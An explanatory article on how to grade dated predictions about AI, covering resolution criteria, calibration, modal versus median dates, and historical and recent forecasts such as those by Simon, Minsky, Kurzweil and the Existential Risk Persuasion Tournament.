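# Dated Predictions About AI: How to Score Them and Learn from Those That Fail

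## What a dated prediction is and the ways it can fail

A dated prediction is a claim that a stated event will, or will not, have happened by a stated date. People have made such claims about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, including the field's founders, company heads, politicians and people who fear what the technology may do. Some forecasters named dates that passed without the predicted event. Others expected an event to take decades, and it happened within a few years. To compare these records, people need an agreed way to tell when a prediction has failed, which takes more than checking the news on the stated date.

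The word "prediction" covers more than dated claims. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including trend lines. A trend line is a curve fitted to past measurements and extended into the future, as with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It becomes a dated prediction only when someone commits to a point on it, such as a specific number of transistors by a specific year.

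A scenario is a story about how things could go, or a statement of what follows if some condition holds. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, give an undated example from the economist Robin Hanson: if someone builds a human-level AI that costs little to copy and run, mass unemployment follows. Other scenarios contain many dates, including AI 2027, which the forecaster Eli Lifland worked on. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detail gives people specific hypotheses to argue with, even when any one of them is unlikely. A story with ten independent details, each 90% likely, has about a 35% chance of being entirely right.

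Some warnings have no date. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design will tend towards certain potentially dangerous behaviours. Armstrong and colleagues judged his argument much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Such a warning may be unsound, but its author can't be faulted for getting the date wrong, and readers can't learn from it when to prepare.

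### Who uses the dates

The AI risk communities are the researchers, forecasters, funders and campaigners who work on severe harm from AI, including human extinction. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They argue a lot about when to prepare, because the dates they expect affect which projects are worth starting. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in two years therefore won't write one, but might if they expected it to take fifteen.

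Funders have the same problem, with larger sums of money at stake. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had a researcher review decades of old AI forecasts to improve its own sense of when AI advances would arrive. The resulting report is Muehlhauser (2016). In 2019 it also commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and receive scores. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) counts 111 questions, about events from six months to more than six years ahead.

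People disagree about how much dated predictions about AI affect funding. In the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critic stated their belief that bad AI timelines had controlled funding at Open Philanthropy, and invited readers to refute it. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, has the impression that forecasters have rarely tied their AI questions to specific decisions. Both could be right, because a funder's general sense of AI timelines may influence a lot of spending even if carefully worded forecasting questions have no effect on it.

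Governments also make dated predictions, and some are vague. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that now "we expect this to happen already next year". More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. In their letter, they accused the Commission of relying on technology executives, The National (2025) reported. 2026 is nearly over, and the prediction still can't be clearly graded because she didn't say what would count as approaching human reasoning.

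### Rewriting a claim until strangers agree

"AI will do a lawyer's job by 2030" is a claim of the same kind. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a similar one in February 2026. He listed lawyers among the office workers most of whose tasks would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as worded in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Fortune (2026) paraphrased the remark as 18 months until law and business graduates are out of luck. That is a claim about jobs, while Suleyman's was about tasks, and one could easily be true without the other.

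The solution is to write resolution criteria, a test fixed in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms, name their sources and cover awkward cases, including what happens if a source stops publishing. They also borrow the Clairvoyance Test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the thing happened. One example that fails is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", since it is unclear how to tell one AI goal from another. The lawyer claim also fails, because the clairvoyant would need to know which lawyer it refers to.

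An ambiguous date is easy to fix. "By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Writing "before January 1, 2030" removes the ambiguity, and Metaculus asks for absolute dates in its *Question Approval Checklist*.

The job is harder to define. On Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money, the question *Will an AI be capable of substituting for a high-quality criminal defense lawyer* requires an AI that can take over every duty of such a lawyer before that date, with public and credible documentation. This is an improvement because it specifies a kind of lawyer and a kind of evidence, but two strangers could still disagree about "high-quality" and "credibly". Since the duties include representing clients in court, a court rule against AI advocates might also make the ability very hard to document.

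Predicting a headcount avoids disputes over grading. Manifold's *Impact of AI* asks whether the United States will have fewer active lawyers in 2030 than the 1,331,290 it had in 2023, according to the American Bar Association's survey. But that count doesn't measure how much of lawyers' work AI does. According to the question's background notes, the number fell in 2020, 2021 and 2022, when no AI was doing a lawyer's job. It could also rise while AI does most of the drafting, if cheaper legal work brings in more clients. Traders on Manifold put this question at 48% and the criminal defence question at 21%. These numbers don't contradict each other, though they mean little because both markets were tiny.

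A version that stays closer to the original might run like this:

> Before January 1, 2030 (UTC), a university, court, bar association or government agency will publish a test in which one AI system works through at least 100 closed client files from US law firms, with no human editing. Practising lawyers who do not know who produced each piece of work will rate the system's work at least as good as the original lawyer's in half the files or more. If several tests qualify, the largest one counts. If nobody publishes such a test by that date, the prediction is void.

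The last sentence prevents a sceptic from winning just because nobody ran the experiment. It gives the claim a way to come out true and a way to come out false, and Metaculus also looks for both in a question. Its staff compare resolution criteria to a legal contract and say that readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome fits the terms.

Making a vague claim precise can leave out part of what it meant. Someone who believed the vague claim can fairly object that working through closed files isn't a lawyer's job. Armstrong and Sotala, who did this with other people's predictions, warn against using it to weaken arguments one dislikes or strengthen those one favours. When no single test captures the idea, Metaculus recommends asking several narrow questions. For lawyers, the blind test and the headcount together would be more informative than either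 alone.

### Flat claims, probabilities and calibration

Perfect criteria for judging a prediction still don't show how sure the speaker is. A reader could take "AI will pass this test before January 1, 2030" to express 60% confidence or 99%. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that if half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the assessment should depend on whether the forecaster held them with 90% confidence or with 50%. A forecaster who was 90% confident was badly overconfident, whereas 50% confidence would have matched the results.

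Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often claims given those probabilities come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten claims at 70% each, about seven should come true, and the three that fail aren't evidence of poor forecasting. If all ten came true, that would hint that the forecaster was underconfident.

Ten claims are too few, though, to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets exactly seven right only 27% of the time, and four or fewer right about 5% of the time. A forecaster whose "70%" claims come true only half the time will still get seven or more right in about one set out of six. AI claims are even harder to judge because they are rarely independent. Ten claims that fall due in the same year all depend on how fast the field moved that year, so ten misses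 may all come from one mistake about its pace.

As Muehlhauser notes, anyone can look well calibrated by assigning a 50% chance to heads on coin flips, which is why proper scoring measures more than calibration.

### Modal year and median date

Many questions about AI are about when something will happen, and an honest answer is a spread of probabilities over years. People commonly reduce this spread to one number, either the modal year or the median date. The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

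These can be years apart. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, published his probabilities for when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Forethought's essay reports a peak in 2028, only a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. The table illustrates this with one invented set of yearly chances that would fit these figures.

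| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 17% | 27% |
| 2029 | 13% | 40% |
| 2030 | 11% | 51% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 37% | 88% |
| After 2050, or never | 12% | |

No single year beats 2028, so that is the mode. But the chances pile up slowly, because so much of the probability lies in a long tail of later years, and the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The event can't come earlier than now and can come very much later, so spreads of this kind nearly always lean the same way, with the mode ahead of the median. (Kokotajlo's dates have since moved. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) his median for a different milestone, the automation of coding, went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and a later update from the AI Futures Project made the group's dates slightly earlier again.)

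Confusing a forecaster's modal year with their median can make them appear to have changed their mind when they haven't. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared its old modal year, 2027, with a newer figure that came from median settings in a model. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so part of the reported delay was only the difference between a mode and a median. Ord adds that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will read it as a median.

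Older predictions seldom came with a range of dates. To compare 95 of them, Armstrong and Sotala had to reduce each to a single date. Armstrong took the midpoint when the predictor gave a range, took the median year when there was one, and used his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years". The resulting dates can be graphed, but they don't show how unsure the predictors were.

### Five verdicts

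Once the due date has passed, or the event has come early, a grader can return one of five verdicts:

- True: the event met the criteria by the date or, for a claim that something would not happen, the date passed without it.
- Date too early: the date arrived and the event had not. It may come a month later or never, and on the due date nobody can tell which.
- Date too late: the event came well before the date that the forecaster named for it.
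- Void: a condition or assumption behind the prediction failed, so there was nothing to test.
- Impossible to grade: the wording is too loose, or the evidence too thin, for fair readers to settle it.

Predicted dates that are too late are easy to miss. If someone predicts an event "by 2050" and privately expects it close to 2050, the prediction still counts as correct if the event happens in 2026, about 24 years earlier than expected. The error is visible only if the forecaster gave a median date, named 2050 as the likely year, or said "not before 2050". A collection of old "by" predictions will therefore show many dates that were too early and almost none that were too late, whatever the forecasters believed.

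A median date should be judged less strictly than a flat claim that the event will happen by that date. If the forecaster's probability distribution is right, the event has an even chance of coming after the median, so a single median date that passes without the event is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

Predictions can also be impossible to grade, either because their wording is vague or because the evidence is unclear. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It could be true of different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions, or billions of people. A 1967 forecast of how many Americans aged 14 and over there would be in 2000 was precise but still hard to check, because the two available sources disagreed and one had figures only for those 15 and older. Metaculus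 sorts such cases slightly differently and scores none of them. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when reality is unclear, and as Annulled when reality is clear but the question was badly specified or its condition was never met.

### What a grade is evidence about

A prediction's grade can be evidence about the forecaster's skill and about AI itself. People tend to confuse the two, but a failed prediction may be strong evidence about one and hardly any evidence about the other.

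In 2021, Lifland's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2060. AI systems then did far better than he expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects. The crowd of other forecasters had also badly underestimated this progress, so the miss was little evidence that Lifland was a worse forecaster than his peers. But it still led him to expect transformative AI sooner, and by July 2022 his median had moved to about 2050, according to the AI Futures Project.

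By contrast, suppose von der Leyen's "next year" had failed an agreed test. If the scientists were right that the date came from company sales talk, it contained little information about AI, so we would learn little about AI from its failure. The failure would count against the executives and the officials who repeated their claims.

Sometimes people should change their beliefs about the world even though the forecaster did nothing wrong. Ord reads Kokotajlo's probability distribution as giving the event a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance during the next. If the current term ends without the event, the next term holds 35 of the remaining 72 percentage points, just under half. The median then moves from 2030 to early 2033 by arithmetic alone. Kokotajlo would have given 72% to what happened, so his record would look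 slightly better, but everyone who shared his distribution should still expect the event later than before.

Grading a group's past predictions can also change how much we trust it, but doesn't settle whether its next prediction is right. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews revisits an article he wrote in 2015, when he worried that effective altruists were wasting effort on a technology that didn't exist. He now thinks he was plainly wrong, and trusts the people who foresaw transformative AI "much, much more". He is still extremely sceptical when some of them predict economic growth of 30% a year, but he writes that in 2015 he would have dismissed the prediction outright.

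## Predictions of AI from the 1950s to 2021

AI became a research field in 1956, when scientists met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Within two years, some of them had predicted what machines would do by certain dates. People still quote these predictions as proof that AI forecasters promise too much too soon. Some of the quotations are accurate, some leave out context, and one of the most famous may be made up.

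### The founders' dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, gave a talk with several predictions for the next ten years. In the version published in 1958, he and his colleague Allen Newell wrote that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, about thirty years after the predicted date. Simon also expected a computer to write music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". He didn't say which critics or how many, so nobody can grade that prediction properly.

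Chess mattered a great deal to these researchers because, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's 2016 review, they believed the essence of great chess playing was also the core of human intelligence. They were wrong. Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, so even a correct prediction of when machines would master chess would have been a poor guide to when they would match general human ability.

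Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to 1965, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists it with a deadline of 1985. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980, but the prediction failed by either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. (People have a comparative advantage in the work where they fall least far behind the machines.) This makes the employment forecast much milder, but it barely weakens the claim about capability, since a machine that can do any work a man can do is at human level whether or not it is cheap enough to use.

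Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He defined neither "generation" nor "substantially", but he added that few parts of the intellect would remain outside the machine's reach. If a generation is thirty years, that was plainly false in 1997. In 1961 Minsky, who was then 33 and died in 2016, had been more careful, saying only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

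The most extreme date attached to Minsky comes from a 1970 article in *Life*, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and there are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser found that the article misspells the name of the robot it is about, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as able to explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said many of the quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

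Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 is also uncertain. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of McCarthy saying anything like that is from 1977, after the early optimism had collapsed. The 1967 quotation should count against Minsky, but not the *Life* one.

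The British mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more likely than not before 2000, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. These forecasts describe slightly different events, but all of them were too early, and the ranges he gave were too narrow.

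### What the sceptics got wrong

The best-known critic of the time was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He correctly expected the field to repeat a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Muehlhauser had expected to find the report weak, but judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

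Dreyfus did worse on chess. He wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with correctly predicting that decent chess computers were a long way off. That is right if "decent" means able to beat the world champion, which took 32 years, but not if it means able to beat Dreyfus.

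Dreyfus also made the broader claim that digital computers might be close to their limits. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that researchers could do nothing "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". But Deep Blue was a digital computer, and so are the machines that now translate languages and write software. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that such achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judge him by the 1965 text, which strongly suggests a limit. Because he gave no date, his error can't be measured in years, which makes it look smaller than Simon's, though it may have been just as large.

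Other sceptics were more careful. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false. Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In the same article, he warned that people tend to extend trends in a straight line although technology grows exponentially, which usually makes their prophecies "far too conservative".

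Armstrong and colleagues think it would have been very hard for an outsider to know whom to trust, because the Dartmouth organisers were the leading experts and their proposal was thoughtful and well structured, while Dreyfus had no background in computing. Muehlhauser is more hopeful. He guesses that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have believed the hype, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he made this guess with hindsight.

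### Optimism after 1973

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had seen how hard the problem was, and few still discussed human-level AI as a possibility within a few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, and these made money for a while. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their own field of a collapse in funding after inflated promises.

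The common story of waves of overpromising combines two kinds of promise. The founders' claims about human-level machines were off by decades. The claims of the 1980s were mainly commercial, and several researchers objected to them at the time.

Dated predictions of superhuman machines returned in the 1990s. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." No superhuman machine existed when the thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge had predicted the means to create one, and someone could argue that the chips and training methods of 2023 were those means. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It is too soon to call this wider forecast a failure, because 2030 has not yet passed.

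Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, made a narrower claim in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (training large neural networks on many examples) would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten.

Hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists in 2021, and they still employ them now that the ten years are over too. The date was too early if the claim was that software would replace the profession. Hinton has since said he meant only reading images, and the result for that claim is less clear, because by 2021 some systems matched specialists on narrow tests. The career advice was worse than the forecast. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and weigh a scan against the patient's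 history, so the advice would have been bad even if software had overtaken people at reading images on schedule.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people remember the ones that went badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection, the 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala looked at how many years ahead each date was.

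Predictions most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert, and 21 of those put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised by this, because experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost none.

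One cynical explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will catch the mistake during the researcher's current career. Another is the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support the second explanation, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

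Forecasters can keep pushing back the date they predict for AI without bad faith or bad reasoning. Suppose AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then about 20 years, and after a decade without AI it is still about 20 years. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1990 and again in 2000 could have been reasoning correctly both times. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes more generally that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive look the same after time has passed.

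Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how the person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

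Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. The table shows his results. It lists researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, separately from other AI researchers.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
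| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about the future. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The collection had other problems. AI Impacts, which researches AI forecasting, reports in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that it cut the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results recorded as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. Muehlhauser found that even the cleaned version was narrow, with about 70% of it coming from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

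Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably had the same faults as old ones, because the 15 that had already failed had the same spread of time horizons as the whole set. AI Impacts found this reasoning flawed because short predictions fail first. If equal numbers of people in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, then by the end of 2010 all three groups of ten-year predictions would have failed, along with two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. The failed predictions would therefore have shorter horizons, on average, than the full set. If the failed predictions match the full set instead, the older and newer predictions must differ in some way.

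### Kurzweil's 86% and other people's grades

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published a long list of predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He based them on the idea that computing power and related technologies grow exponentially. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he graded 147 of them himself, marking 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. His widely repeated figure of 86% correct combines the first two groups. He still cited that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

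Other graders were much harsher. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same book's predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, even though Armstrong told them to accept anything that had come true by 2011. Volunteers on the site Youtopia, who didn't get the statements in random order, rated 30% true and 57% false. The strictest grader used a different list, from Wikipedia, which covers several of Kurzweil's books and target years up to 2019. That grader rated 59 predictions and passed only 4 (7%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, partly because the list includes predictions for 2019, which a later panel of volunteers found considerably less accurate than those for 2009.

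Some of the gap comes from graders reading ordinary words differently. Kurzweil predicted that "cables are disappearing" and that computer components would communicate by short-distance wireless. He marked this correct because wireless devices were spreading and he hadn't said cables would be gone. The strict grader marked it wrong because cables hadn't come close to disappearing by 2022. Kurzweil's reading is defensible, but it makes the prediction much less interesting, since some wireless devices were already on sale in 1999.

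Graders also differ in how they score predictions that list several things. Kurzweil predicted computers with high-resolution displays in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He rated this "essentially correct", pointing to e-readers, small music players and a computer worn on the wrist. The strict grader failed it because it named all four sizes and only the book-sized computers existed. A grader who split it into four predictions could have scored it one out of four.

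Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted in one sentence of his book that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and in the next that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer in Armstrong's study marked the bold claim false and the dull one true, which made Kurzweil 50% accurate on roads. The number of predictions in the book was also a matter of choice. Kurzweil counted 108 in an early self-assessment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and 147 in a later review, while Armstrong counted 172.

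The largest disagreement is over how to score predictions that come true late. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. IBM was building one to start work in 2012, so he argued that critics were wrong to dismiss the prediction. He defends such near misses with the example of a bet he made in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. If one passes in 2033, he says, he will lose the bet but his vision of the future will still be "essentially correct".

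He has a point, because the person who bet against him doubted much more than the exact year. Being four years late on a 27-year forecast is far better than expecting the event never to happen. But the 86% measures whether he described the future roughly right, so it shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of his dates. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific predictions. They trusted his self-assessment much less, and inferred from it that he doesn't learn well from his mistakes.

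### Are AI dates always too early?

The founders predicted human-level AI decades too early, and so did many ordinary researchers. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser cites, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years. No such computer existed by 2022, so 59% had picked a period that was too early. This is good evidence that researchers in the field's first decades underestimated the problem.

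The failed predictions of human-level AI aren't good evidence that AI dates are always too early. Until human-level AI exists, a date can be proved wrong only by passing, so every date known to be wrong, such as those in the 1980s, was too early. Many of the dates haven't passed yet. In the cleaned dataset, AI Impacts found that the median year by which predictors thought human-level AI more likely than not was 2037. Predictors who said 2060 may still turn out to have been much too late.

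Events that have already happened give a fairer test of predictions, and they show errors in both directions. Simon's date for chess was thirty years too early. Kurzweil wrote in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human players "by the year 2000", according to AI for Good, a United Nations platform, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. After that victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and exam questions after 2021 made the same kind of mistake as Hut.

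People who publish dates also tend to expect AI sooner than others in their field. All six of the pre-1980 public predictions that AI Impacts examined put AI less than 30 years away, whereas the median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years. In later surveys, people tended to give dates about a decade further off than similar people did in public statements. The wider field may therefore be more cautious than a confident date in a newspaper suggests, which is a reason to look for a survey but not to add twenty years to every forecast. Armstrong and Sotala drew a different lesson from their 95 dates, which was to greatly increase the uncertainty around any date for AI and take seriously the chance that it comes sooner as well as later.

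## Forecasts of AI progress tested between 2022 and 2026

Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about events narrower than the arrival of human-level AI, such as the best score on a particular test at the end of a particular year. The dates for many of these forecasts have now passed. When forecasters were badly wrong about what AI can do, the event usually came much earlier than they expected. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected little change by now.

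### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The researchers' median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six, about the even split that good median dates should produce. Their median date for AI writing a decent high-school history essay was 2023, and AI could do this by then.

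Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people, and the forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones were reached before the researchers' median dates. Some had already been reached when the researchers answered. For example, AI had already beaten the best poker players, but the median date for that was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had put four to ten years away.

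None of the 2022 dates could have been found too early, because the earliest median date was 2024 and no date had passed when Alexander did his grading. Only dates that were too late could fail. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as they did, which is better evidence that the forecasts were too late. If the researchers' ranges had been right, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have come that early.

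*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. Grace had designed these as two ways of asking nearly the same thing, yet the answers were 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that survey results vary greatly with the wording. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore depends heavily on which question the writer picked.

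### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers who publish at AI conferences aren't necessarily good at forecasting. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

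Four of those questions were about AI test results. MATH and MMLU are the mathematics and exam benchmarks whose results surprised forecasters after 2021. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students. The table shows the probability each group gave the result that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

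| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to say each group made one large mistake, and the superforecasters' was worse.

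The superforecasters' caution helped them on other topics. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50 and the real figure was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much machinery would be built to pull carbon dioxide out of the air, and the experts were again further off. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. To know which group to trust on AI, a participant in the tournament would have had to know in advance that AI would advance quickly.

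Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change, and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

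The organisers also checked whether accuracy on these short-run questions correlated with views about human extinction and other long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who worry about AI nor people who dismiss the worry can use the tournament to argue that the better forecasters agree with them. The test is also weak, because it used 38 questions, most of them not about AI, and skill at predicting next year's benchmark score may not help much in judging the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

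### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters had earlier chances to learn from this mistake. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran the 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU, then ran another for 2023 after the first contest's results were known. Forecasters again predicted slower progress than occurred, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

A survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, went better. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and they were not typical of the public or AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI, a research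 group that tracks AI progress, published the results.

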